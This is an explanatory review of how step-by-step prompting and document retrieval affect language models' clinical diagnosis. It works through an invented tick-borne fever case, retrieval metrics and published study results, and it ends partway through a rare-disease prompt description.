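# Chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval-augmented generation in clinical diagnosis

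## What step-by-step prompting and document retrieval do in a diagnosis

Chain-of-thought prompting and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) are techniques for improving the answers of a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next words. Chain-of-thought prompting, or step-by-step prompting, instructs the model to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. RAG searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, the model's input text. Developers of medical systems often combine the two. *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* (Miao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 67 RAG systems, 23 of which served diagnosis or other clinical decisions. Nineteen of the 67 added chain-of-thought prompting at the stage where the model writes its answer.

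### From findings to a ranked list

Diagnosis means working out which disease explains a patient's symptoms and signs. In *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) define the computer's task as taking in symptoms, medical history and test results and producing a diagnosis. Several diseases usually fit at first, so doctors draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, and reorder it as results arrive. A language model can produce the same kind of list. In *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis*, Dinc, Bardak and colleagues (2025) instructed their models to name at least ten diagnoses, from most to least likely. They released the findings in stages, starting with the patient's story and physical examination, then basic blood tests and imaging, and, for the hardest cases, specialised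 tests.

In an invented example, a 41-year-old man developed a fever and a headache eight days after hiking in North Carolina in early June. Three days later, a rash appeared on his wrists and ankles. He remembers no tick bite and has no stiff neck. Blood tests show low sodium and too few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. This description is the input. The top diagnosis in a good output would be Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a dangerous bacterial infection that ticks transmit, with ehrlichiosis (also tick-borne), meningococcal disease, measles and a drug reaction below it.

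Getting from findings to a diagnosis takes reasoning as well as recall. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, describe a repeating cycle of abduction, deduction and induction. Abduction means proposing diseases that would explain the findings. Deduction means working out what else each disease should produce, or which test would distinguish it from the others. Induction means weighing the evidence so far and choosing the most probable disease. For the hiker, abduction suggests spotted fever, deduction predicts a low platelet count, and induction ranks the disease higher when the count is low.

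An examination question can describe the same patient and still be easier to answer. Questions in MedQA, a widely used test set from the US medical licensing examination, come with a handful of possible answers, so the model can skip abduction, the step of proposing possible diagnoses. A model that would never have thought of spotted fever can still pick it out of five names or reach it by eliminating the other four. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) contrasts the few choices in such a question with the very large, even infinite, range of answers open to someone who has to supply their own. In *Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine*, Jin, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out that patients arrive without options, and so warn against reading examination scores as clinical usefulness.

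Answer options can also force an error. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) includes cases whose true diagnosis is missing from the choices, so any answer is wrong. Because the probabilities must add up to one over the options supplied, a wrong disease can receive a high probability merely for being the least implausible. A single question also can't reproduce the course of a consultation. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *ROUNDS* that a user may supply findings over several turns, ask for a diagnosis without naming candidates, and later bring in somebody else's opinion.

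### Skipped steps and missing knowledge

A Google team developed chain-of-thought prompting, the remedy for skipped inferences. Until then, users commonly showed a model a few sample questions with their answers and then posed a new one, which worked badly on problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working to each sample. In their best-known example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The old sample gave only the answer, 11, while the new one first works out that two cans hold six balls and that five plus six is eleven. After a few such samples (eight for most of their arithmetic tests), a large enough model writes out its own steps for the next question. The team expected this to help because a model that breaks a problem into parts can use more computation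 on problems with more parts. Readers can also check the written steps for mistakes, though the team cautioned that the steps do not fully reveal the computation behind an answer. Some of the faulty chains the team examined were missing a step, and others were based on a misreading of the question.

Prompts no longer need sample chains of reasoning. Jin and colleagues recommend ending the prompt with "Let's think step-by-step", and reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering, do so without being prompted. In the hiker's case, a model that jumps to its answer may make the dangerous mistake of letting "no tick bite" rule out every tick-borne disease. If it writes out the inference, it has to state the false claim that patients always notice the bite, which a doctor can easily spot. The steps cannot supply facts, so a model that never learned how spotted fever affects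 blood tests will not learn it by reasoning longer.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) addressed the drawbacks of storing knowledge only in a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. People can't easily extend or revise this memory, users get little insight into where a statement came from, and the model sometimes produces plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations. Lewis and colleagues added a second memory made of ordinary text. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, trained a search component to find the passages that best fit a question, and passed these with the question to a model that wrote the answer. In the simpler of their two versions, the system calculates the probability of an answer by multiplying a score for how well each passage fits the question by the probability of the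 answer given that passage, then adding the results. Because the second memory is readable text, people can inspect and edit it, and they can update it by replacing documents instead of retraining the model. This is a large part of the method's appeal in medicine, where guidelines and drug warnings change every year.

Most later medical systems are simpler than the original. In the text-based systems that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, developers generally use a ready-made language model and search tool, and put the retrieved passages straight into the prompt.

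### How a passage reaches the prompt

A developer first has to choose a corpus, the collection of documents that the system will search. Clinical guidelines contain expert consensus on how to recognise and treat a disease, but they are most useful once somebody has thought of that disease. Research abstracts cover rare conditions and recent findings, but also include a great deal that is irrelevant to any given patient. Disease catalogues are organised by disease, as Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man (OMIM) is for genetic disorders. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) provides a standard vocabulary of abnormalities, so that "low platelets" and "thrombocytopenia" count as the same finding.

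A system can also search past patient records for an earlier patient with a similar clinical picture and a settled diagnosis. Using these records raises privacy problems, and any mistakes the earlier doctors made carry over into the results. A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between named things. For example, a "causes" link might run from spotted fever to low platelets. A program can follow such links from findings to diseases, or look up what distinguishes two similar diseases. Jin and colleagues recommend systematic reviews, textbooks and guidelines for general medical use. Some of the systems that Ren and colleagues describe search guidelines, similar cases and the research literature separately and then merge the results.

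Next the developer splits the documents into passages, which the system searches and retrieves. A short passage can lose the context that gives it meaning. For example, "it begins on the wrists and ankles" is useless if the disease is named only in the previous passage. A long passage includes irrelevant material and takes up more of the prompt. Lewis and colleagues used blocks of 100 words with no overlap. Many later developers let neighbouring passages overlap a little. A research abstract, at roughly 250 words, can be used whole.

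An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the text in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The developer does this once, in advance. When a case arrives, the same or a matching model turns the query into a list of the same length, and the system looks for the passages nearest to it. The usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

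cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q and p are the embeddings of the query and a passage, each a list of numbers. The product q · p multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results, while ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are the lengths of the embeddings when pictured as arrows in space. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With only three numbers each, a query (2, 1, 0) and a passage (4, 2, 1) have a product of 10 and lengths of about 2.24 and 4.58, which gives a cosine of 0.98. A passage at (0, 1, 3) scores 0.14 against the same query. A system that keeps the top k passages calculates the cosine for every passage in the corpus, or uses a faster approximate search, and returns the k passages with the highest scores.

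Closeness in meaning is only a rough guide to clinical relevance. "No stiff neck" and "stiff neck" share nearly all their content, so a query saying that the hiker has no stiff neck may well retrieve passages on meningitis. Miao and colleagues write that embedding search often misses negation and hierarchy, such as the relation between a disease and its subtypes. Some developers add an older method that scores passages by the words they share with the query, which helps with exact drug and disease names but not with negation.

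Many systems follow the search with a reranker, a second, slower model that reorders the passages found. The embedding model represents each passage before the question is known, whereas the reranker processes the query and passage together, so it can detect that a passage concerns the wrong disease or age group. This requires a new computation for every pair, so developers run the reranker on perhaps fifty candidates and never on the whole corpus. Conventional RAG omits this stage. It searches once, using the case or question itself as the query, and passes the top passages to the model unfiltered.

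The system then builds the prompt, typically from an instruction, the patient's findings and the numbered passages. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in, but Jin and colleagues warn that models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt, even well below that limit. The order of the passages can therefore matter as well as how many there are. The model's answer gives the ranked diagnoses and, if the instructions call for them, the numbers of the passages behind each statement. A doctor can open a cited passage to check whether it supports the statement, which the citation alone does not guarantee.

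### Measuring the search and the diagnosis

A wrong final answer could come from poor search results or from poor use of good results, so researchers measure the two separately. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) evaluates the search using "must-have statements", the facts that a proper answer to a question needs. A passage is relevant if it contains information that at least one of those statements requires. Precision at k is the share of the top k passages that are relevant. Coverage at k is the share of the needed facts that those k passages contain. The miss rate is the share of questions for which none of the top k passages is relevant.

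Suppose that experts decide on four needed facts for the hiker:

- A. The rash of spotted fever typically begins on the wrists and ankles.
- B. Many patients remember no tick bite.
- C. Low platelets and low sodium are common in the disease.
- D. Antibody tests are usually negative in the first week, so a negative result does not rule it out.

A conventional search, with the full case description as its query, returns these eight passages:

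| Rank | Subject of the passage | Needed fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ring-shaped rash of Lyme disease | none |
| 2 | How the rash of spotted fever spreads | A |
| 3 | Stiff neck and rash in meningitis | none |
| 4 | A hiker with spotted fever and a rash on the wrists | A |
| 5 | Clothing that keeps ticks off | none |
| 6 | Spotted fever in patients who recall no bite | B |
| 7 | The rash of measles | none |
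| 8 | Heat rash after exercise | none |

Three of the eight passages are relevant, so precision is 3/8, or 37.5%. They contain two of the four facts, A and B, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. Passage 4 is relevant but adds nothing to coverage because it repeats a fact from passage 2. A developer choosing k has to trade precision against coverage. Cutting the list to the top four would raise precision to 50% (two of four) but halve coverage to 25%, because it would drop fact B.

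Both figures depend on the experts' list of needed facts. A doctor might find the measles passage useful, since the measles rash starts on the face and this contrast helps to rule measles out. But the passage counts as noise because the contrast isn't on the list. The 50% coverage figure also doesn't measure how much the missing facts matter. Fact D is missing here, and without it a model may rank the right diagnosis lower after a negative antibody test on the fourth day of illness.

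The standard measure for the diagnosis itself is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct disease is among the model's first k answers. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) calculated it for every k from 1 to 10 in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*. For example, if a model ranks the correct disease first for four of ten patients, second to fifth for three, and sixth to tenth for one, and never names it for the other two, its top-1 accuracy is 40%, its top-5 accuracy 70% and its top-10 accuracy 80%. Because top-k accuracy never falls as k increases, a top-10 figure from one study can't be fairly compared with a top-1 figure from another.

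Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a correct diagnosis. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* found that the answer key in the studies it reviewed could come from the patient's record, the person who wrote the case or a panel of specialists. Evaluators must then decide how closely an answer has to match the key. If the key has "Rocky Mountain spotted fever" and the model offers "tick-borne rickettsial infection", a strict judge will reject the answer, while a lenient one may accept it. Dinc and colleagues gave credit for closely related diagnoses as well as exact ones. For rare diseases, *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy of traditional rare-disease decision support tools* describes a stricter procedure, in which software converts each of the model's answers to an identifier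 in a disease catalogue and compares it with the identifier of the true diagnosis.

### How the methods can help or mislead each other

Conventional RAG uses the hiker's whole story as the query, and some of the details retrieve the wrong documents. The search returned a passage on clothing because the story mentioned a trail, and one on heat rash because it mentioned exercise. A model that has already reasoned about the case can write better queries. Once its reasoning points to spotted fever, it can search for that disease's blood findings and for the reliability of antibody tests in the first week, the two facts that the first search missed. Retrieved sources can also correct the reasoning. If one step wrongly states that antibodies appear within a day or two, the model may drop that step when a guideline passage contradicts it. Ren and colleagues therefore treat retrieval as a way to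 test hypotheses as well as to fill gaps. A system may search before it reasons (retrieve-first) or use its reasoning to write the query (reason-first), and the choice affects which of these benefits it can get.

The same connection can carry an error from the model's first guess into its search. Suppose the model first guesses Lyme disease, which is reasonable after a hike in tick season, and searches for the disease's rash and treatment. The search returns eight accurate passages about Lyme disease, but they cover none of the four facts the hiker needs. Yet the output looks better supported than before because each sentence has a real citation. Doctors call this kind of mistake premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives. Searching from the guess makes the mistake harder to notice because the results are about the guess. The mistake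 may also be harder to undo, since the model's earlier text stays in the conversation, and Fang and colleagues point to evidence that such history can anchor a model to its first assumptions.

Bad passages can also mislead a model that would otherwise reason well. In the conventional search above, the top result described the Lyme disease rash, so a model that would have considered spotted fever first might instead use its first three steps to consider Lyme.

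Some simple accounting shows how one and the same search could help a weak model and harm a strong one. Let g be the share of cases that a model gets right on its own, a the share of those right answers that survive when the passages are added, and r the share of its wrong answers that the passages put right. Accuracy with retrieval is then

g × a + (1 − g) × r

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model keeps 95% of its right answers after retrieval (a = 0.95) and corrects 15% of its wrong ones (r = 0.15). A model that was right in 50% of cases improves to 55%, but one that was right in 90% falls to 87%, because it has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to correct. If g is the model's accuracy without retrieval, retrieval raises accuracy only when (1 − g) × r is larger than g × (1 − a). A stronger model may also be better at ignoring a poor passage, which would raise a and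 could cancel the loss, so the formula alone is not enough to predict which models will gain.

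## Step-by-step reasoning without retrieved sources

When a system that reasons in steps and also searches for sources makes a better diagnosis, either technique may be the reason. To separate their effects, researchers need to know how accurate a model is when it reasons without sources. In the simplest comparison, they test a model on the same cases with and without a request to think step by step. More elaborate prompts specify the steps.

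### Prompts modelled on doctors' methods

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, compared a plain step-by-step prompt with four that imitate ways doctors reason. Each prompt contained an instruction and two sample cases with worked answers. In one sample, an 80-year-old woman becomes breathless and drowsy shortly after hip surgery and has petechiae (tiny spots of bleeding in the skin) on her chest. She has a fat embolism, in which fat from the bone marrow enters the blood and blocks small vessels. The table shows each prompt's worked answer for her case and how often two OpenAI models diagnosed new cases correctly with that prompt.

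| Prompt | Worked answer for the woman | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Notes the surgery, the petechiae and the need for oxygen, then names fat embolism | 46% | 76% |
| Differential diagnosis | Lists six causes of breathlessness after bone surgery, then uses the petechiae to choose | 38% | 78% |
| Intuitive | Matches the whole pattern of findings to fat embolism in one sentence | 48% | 77% |
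| Analytic | Explains how fat droplets inflame small vessels and block others in the lungs and brain | 40% | 78% |
| Bayesian | Starts at a probability of 0.05% and raises it with each finding, up to 60% | 42% | 72% |

The new cases were 518 diagnostic questions from MedQA (498 for GPT-4, because of technical errors). Savage and colleagues removed the answer options so that the models had to supply the diagnosis. GPT-3.5 got 31% right when it answered directly and 46% with the plain prompt. Some of that difference may be due to the two sample cases, which the direct prompt lacked. GPT-3.5 did significantly worse when asked for a differential diagnosis or a physiological explanation than it did with the plain prompt. For GPT-4, no prompt differed significantly from the plain one. On about 300 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-4 got 38% right with the plain prompt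 and 34% with the differential diagnosis prompt, which was also not a significant difference.

The Bayesian prompt requires the most of the model and had the lowest score with GPT-4. Bayesian reasoning starts with a disease's probability before the findings are known, then multiplies its odds by a likelihood ratio for each finding. This ratio is how many times as common the finding is in patients with the disease as in those without it. In one sample's worked answer, petechiae raise the probability of fat embolism from 0.05% to 5%. That multiplies the odds by about 105, which implies that petechiae are about 105 times as common in patients with fat embolism as in comparable patients without it. The sample gives no source for such a figure. The other sample concerns a man with Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack. Its worked answer ends by giving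 a heart attack a probability of 55% but diagnoses Dressler syndrome. A model that copied this style would produce numbers but might not do the calculation.

Savage and colleagues suggest three reasons why doctors' methods did not make GPT-4 more accurate. It may reason differently from people, it may reach an answer first and then explain it in the requested style, or it may already have extracted all it could from the case descriptions. The third explanation is hard to believe for the journal cases, where GPT-4 was wrong more than 60% of the time.

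A false step in the written reasoning was some indication that the answer was wrong. In a sample of 100 GPT-4 explanations, 65% of the explanations for wrong answers contained a false step, compared with 18% of those for right answers. At GPT-4's accuracy of 76%, an answer with a false step would therefore be wrong about half the time, and an answer without one about 12% of the time.

Another kind of prompt makes the model organise the case before diagnosing it. In *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet only the text of 322 "Diagnosis Please" quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. The baseline prompt asked the model to reason step by step from a differential diagnosis to its top three answers. In the two-step version, the model first sorted the case into twelve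 categories, such as past illnesses, medications and imaging findings, writing "No information provided" for any empty category, and then received the diagnostic prompt. In a summary-only version, a fresh session received the sorted summary without the original text.

The top diagnosis was right in 56.5% of cases at baseline, 60.6% with the two-step prompt and 56.2% from the summary alone. The two-step prompt corrected 27 of the baseline's 140 wrong answers but changed 14 of the 182 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of 13 cases that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042). In the previous section's formula for retrieval, a was 92% and r was 19%.

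In one of the corrected cases, the patient had a recurrent rash, which doctors had identified as an acute neutrophilic dermatosis, and later developed lesions in the midbrain. The model's baseline answer was neuro-Behçet's disease, and its list didn't include the correct diagnosis, neuro-Sweet disease. After sorting the findings, the model put neuro-Sweet disease first and moved Behçet's down because the patient had no mouth or genital ulcers. When given only the summary, it returned to neuro-Behçet's. Either the summary leaves something out, or the model benefits from having the case in two forms. The model was asked to reason step by step in all three versions, so the four points measure the value of organising the findings, and the value of reasoning itself remains unknown.

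Both studies tested models that developers have long since replaced. Later prompts cover narrower fields, and the next section describes one of them, a five-step prompt for rare diseases.

### Losses on records and notes

Asking models to reason step by step usually worsened their performance on hospital records, which are less tidy than quiz cases and contain abbreviations, copied passages and old problems mixed with new ones. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included choosing a diagnosis, extracting symptoms and events, assigning billing codes, answering questions and writing summaries. Each model did every task twice, once giving only the answer and once reasoning step by step first.

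Of the 95 models, 82 scored lower with the step-by-step prompt. The other 13 gained at most 2.2 points on a 100-point scale, and 10 gained less than one. (In a companion paper, the same group counts 11 models that gained.) The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 44.8 to 43.3, and GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7. To check whether the wording of the prompts had caused the drop, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on four strong models with four more pairs of prompts, and the scores fell every time.

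Weaker models generally lost more. The strongest fifth lost an average of 5.8% of their score and the weakest fifth 9.9%. Wu and colleagues report an almost perfectly linear relationship between strength and loss, but it is based on five group averages, and individual models differ widely from it. Qwen3-32B, near the top, lost 16% with its built-in reasoning on, while a version of Qwen3 with a fiftieth of the parameters gained 9%. Step-by-step prompting can also lower small models' scores on examination-style questions. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (2026), it lowered the score of the smallest version of Google's Gemma-3 by 6.9 points and that of the next size up by 3.9.

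Tasks that depend on exact numbers and shorthand were most at risk. Wu and colleagues found that the reasoning behind wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count, than the reasoning behind right ones. Longer chains were also associated with larger losses. GPT-4o lost about 5% on the cases where it wrote least and about 15% where it wrote most. Difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, even though difficult cases tend to produce longer chains, because the model's direct answers to the same cases held up much better.

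Wu and colleagues also measured how closely the reasoning kept to the record, using the share of the record's medical concepts that the reasoning mentioned (coverage) and the share of concepts in either text that appeared in both (overlap). If a record mentions ten concepts and the reasoning mentions eight, six of them from the record, coverage is 60% and overlap is 50%, or six of twelve. Where both were high, answers were more accurate and the step-by-step prompt reduced accuracy less.

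Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to check the chains for errors in three tasks, two of which were diagnosis from hospital records. It flagged unsupported or false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and in 23% to 28% of those from three other models. One of these, Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained mainly on questions and answers, also left out important facts in 88% of its chains. A clinical expert reviewed a sample, confirmed nearly all the errors o3 had flagged, and noticed that models sometimes treated a past illness as a current one. Wu and colleagues conclude that mistakes accumulate over a long chain, especially when it drifts from the patient's record.

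Some of the loss may come from how answers were scored, since a model may put a sound answer in the wrong form after writing out long reasoning. Extraction tasks gave credit only when the model recovered an item with all its attributes, and summaries were scored on word overlap with a reference text. In *Benchmarking large language models for pathogen–disease classification in post-acute infection syndromes*, a step-by-step prompt lowered the balanced accuracy of one large model, Qwen2.5-72B, from 0.81 to 0.68, and 25.8% of its outputs were invalid.

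Unlike asking for reasoning, adding worked examples raised most models' scores. In the companion paper, *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added five randomly chosen examples to each prompt, and 91 of the 95 models improved. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, rose from 44.2 to 51.4 with the examples but fell to 42.1 when asked to reason. The examples showed what counted as an answer, which the models could not work out by reasoning about the patient.

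Faisal (2026), in *When Reasoning Hurts*, found a similar loss in a newer model. Faisal had models turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a SOAP note, which has sections for the patient's account (subjective), the findings (objective), the assessment and the plan. Instead of using a step-by-step prompt, Faisal switched the models' built-in reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.515 to 0.454 on a composite of seven measures of similarity to a reference note. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B lost less than 0.01 each.

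Those averages give equal weight to three collections of very different sizes, one with only ten conversations. Weighting all 326 conversations equally would shrink GPT-5.4's loss from about 0.06 to 0.04, which is still far larger than the other models' losses. Two AI judges also gave its notes lower scores when it reasoned step by step, by 0.8 and 1.1 points on a five-point scale. Faisal's explanation is that the task rewards compressing what was said into a fixed format, and open-ended deliberation interferes with this.

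### Why diagnosis may gain where extraction loses

When a model extracts a drug dose from a record, the record already states the answer, and each sentence of reasoning beforehand is another chance to misread the dose or add something the record doesn't contain. A diagnosis, however, usually isn't stated in the findings. The model has to combine several findings with knowledge of diseases, and writing out intermediate conclusions lets it use them in later steps. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models in general, citing a benchmark in which extra reasoning helped with arithmetic, logic and strategic games but did little for simple factual questions and sometimes made the answers worse.

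*PsychiatryBench* (2025) supports this account. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on psychiatric tasks with and without its thinking mode. Thinking raised the model's score on diagnosis from 78.0% to 85.0% but lowered its score on a set of mental-health questions from 83.5% to 79.3%. The average over all tasks barely changed, so the average alone would not reveal these effects.

The French test *MediQAl* separates questions that need several steps of reasoning from those that test factual understanding. On multiple-choice questions, ordinary models scored about 5.5 points lower on reasoning than on understanding, while reasoning models scored about 2 points lower. When the models had to write their own answers, the gap was 7.8 points for ordinary models and 7.3 for reasoning models. Reasoning seems to help models choose among given answers more than it helps them come up with their own.

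Diagnosis and extraction also overlap in practice, because diagnosing from a hospital record requires extracting the findings first. Two of the three tasks in which o3 found so many false claims were diagnostic. Sonoda and colleagues' two-step prompt may have worked because it had the model collect the findings before reasoning about them.

### Oral examinations

In all these studies, the model receives its information at the start. Medical schools also use oral examinations, in which the student has to ask for each finding. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts this format for language models. Its cases come from published case reports, and 990 remained after physicians reviewed them. The model starts with a line or two about the patient, asks about symptoms, requests physical examinations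 and gives a provisional diagnosis. It then orders blood tests and scans and gives a final diagnosis.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the six models tested. Its top diagnosis was right in 17% of cases before the tests and 35% after them, but in 69% when it received the whole case at once. The other five scored between 16% and 32% in the interactive examination and between 47% and 63% with full information. The scoring somewhat widens the gap between the two formats, because only the interactive version required the model to have ordered at least one relevant test for a correct diagnosis to count.

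Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures by cause. It attributed 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to premature closure, 90 to inadequate investigations, and 9 to errors in diagnostic codes. The first two causes account for 87% of the failures.

In one case of premature closure, a 28-year-old man had sudden, severe pain in the upper abdomen. The model initially gave pancreatitis a confidence of 0.7 and peptic ulcer 0.2. Blood tests showed very high levels of pancreatic enzymes, so the model diagnosed pancreatitis with a confidence of 1.0 and stopped. He did have pancreatitis, but a chronic duodenal ulcer had caused it by narrowing the gut and blocking the duct from the pancreas. The model never tested for an ulcer, although it had listed one as a possibility. This failure could equally be classed as inadequate investigation, so the boundary between the two categories is uncertain.

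All six models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, also tended to become more confident in any diagnosis they kept, whether or not it was right. Missing medical knowledge was probably not their main problem, because they could diagnose many more of the same patients when they had all the findings. A search for pancreatitis would only have added support for the model's first answer, as the search for Lyme disease did in the hiker's case.

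### Models that reason without being told

For several years, developers improved medical answers mainly by writing better prompts. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) dates the end of this period to OpenAI's o1, whose preview version far outperformed earlier models given elaborate prompts on medical test questions. Developers commonly train such reasoning models by rewarding chains of reasoning that end in a correct answer, so asking them to think step by step may add little.

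In *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a step-by-step prompt still helps models answer medical questions. They collected 862 hard multiple-choice questions from existing medical tests and ran several models with and without the prompt. GPT-4o, an ordinary model, averaged 18% across nine groups of questions without the prompt and 26% with it. With the prompt, the average rose from 25% to 28% for o1-mini and from 28% to 33% for o3-mini, both reasoning models.

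More than half of o3-mini's gain came from one group of questions, on which its score rose from 15% to 40%. Over the other eight groups, the prompt added about 7 points for GPT-4o, 2.5 for o3-mini and 2 for o1-mini. Even these figures may overstate the prompt's effect, because Shao and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the tested models had answered correctly. A model that fails a question will sometimes get it right on a second attempt, whatever the prompt.

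Instructions to reason step by step did not help most reasoning models on clinical records. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.1 points lower with the instruction, and the thinking version of Qwen3-Next scored 1.0 point lower. In the pathogen study, the reasoning model QwQ-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.71 with or without it.

Results for built-in reasoning, as distinct from prompted reasoning, vary by model. In *PsychiatryBench*, built-in reasoning raised the average score of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 from 81.5% to 83.7% but did not improve Gemini 2.5 Flash's. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (2026) tested seven models on 47 real hospital admission records. DeepSeek-R1 earned full marks on 30 records and its non-reasoning counterpart on 28, while a reasoning version of GPT-4o earned full marks on 30 and the ordinary version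 on 21. With so few records, the differences among the seven models were not statistically significant.

More reasoning does not reliably produce better answers. In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains than Gemini 3 Pro but answered fewer open-ended questions correctly (80.9% against 88.9%). Its mistakes included arguing in circles and leaving out possible diagnoses. The two models differ in many other ways, so comparing versions of the same model is more informative. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL, which can process images, on cases that unfolded over several turns. At the largest size, the reasoning version was less accurate in most specialties. On kidney disease it scored 0.759, against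 0.983 for the non-reasoning version. A study that adds retrieval to such a model therefore has to use the same reasoning setting with and without retrieval, or it may attribute to retrieval a change that the setting caused.

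## Searching before reasoning or reasoning before searching

Developers who want a model to reason in steps and also use sources have to decide which comes first. The system can search using the patient's description and have the model reason with the results, or the model can reason from memory first and its written steps can serve as the search query. Few medical systems make written reasoning so central. Of the 67 RAG systems that Miao and colleagues reviewed, only five used chain-of-thought prompting to organise the system's inferences, rather than as a general request to show the working when answering.

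### The two orders as procedures

In both procedures, the note is the written description of the patient, and k is the number of passages that the search returns.

Retrieve-first:

1. Search. Input: the note. Output: the k passages closest to it.
2. Rerank. Input: the note and the k passages. Output: the best passage or passages.
3. Reason and answer. Input: the instructions, the note and the best passages. Output: written steps and a ranked list of diagnoses.

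Reason-first:

1. Reason. Input: the instructions and the note. Output: written steps, usually ending in a provisional list.
2. Search. Input: the written steps. Output: the k passages closest to them.
3. Rerank. Input: the written steps and the k passages. Output: the best passage or passages.
4. Answer. Input: the note, the written steps and the best passages. Output: a ranked list of diagnoses.

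Searching before reasoning takes one run of the model, while reasoning before searching takes two. The larger difference is that a passage retrieved before the reasoning can influence every step of it, and may bring up a disease that the model would never have proposed. A bad passage can also mislead the model at every step. When the reasoning comes first, the query can be better focused, but the search is unlikely to find a disease that the model has not already considered, and the passage can change only the final answer.

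### An early test with ChatGPT

In an early test of retrieval for rare diseases, *Rare disease diagnosis using knowledge guided retrieval augmentation for ChatGPT*, Zelin, Chung and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to a collection of texts on 717 rare diseases. The system was retrieve-first. For each query, it retrieved the three most relevant documents and passed them to the model. The test patients came from published case reports, one for each of 30 diseases, and the model received only the findings extracted from each report. Zelin and colleagues tried a plain prompt, one that also asked for an explanation, and one that added role play.

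| Prompt | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | 40% |
| With explanation | 23% | 43% |
| With role play | 23% | 40% |

With only 30 cases, each case accounts for 3.3 percentage points of accuracy. Retrieval raised the number of correct diagnoses from 11 to 12 with the plain prompt and from 7 to 13 with the explanation prompt. Most of the larger gain made up for the correct diagnoses lost by asking for an explanation. The best combination got only two more cases right than the plain prompt without retrieval.

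Of the three prompts, the explanation prompt is the closest to chain-of-thought prompting, and later accounts have treated it as chain-of-thought. But the two may differ in an important way. If a model names the disease before explaining it, the explanation cannot have influenced the choice. Role play lowered accuracy as much as the explanation prompt did, which suggests that GPT-3.5 was sensitive to any change in the prompt, whether or not the change made it reason.

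### A comparison on rare diseases

Wang et al. (2025, revised in February 2026) compared the two orders directly. They asked models to name the patient's rare disease and, in a separate task, the gene responsible. Each task required exactly ten answers, ranked by likelihood. Ranking the genes is useful because genetic testing often finds many variants of uncertain importance, and the ranking helps in choosing which to examine first.

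The team used two 70-billion-parameter models. Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct (hereafter Llama) is an ordinary model from Meta. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B (hereafter DeepSeek) is a Llama model that the company DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. The team tested each model under five conditions: a plain prompt, reasoning alone, conventional RAG, retrieve-first and reason-first.

For reasoning, the team wrote a prompt with five steps. The version for genes instructs the model to:

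1. extract the patient's abnormalities as HPO terms and sort them into 23 categories, such as the nervous system, the limbs and growth;
2. consider how the patient's age, sex and ethnicity affect the likelihood that each gene is involved;
3. find the genes known to be associated with the abnormalities;
4. narrow these down by inheritance pattern, effect on function and known harmful variants;
5. rank the ten most likely genes.

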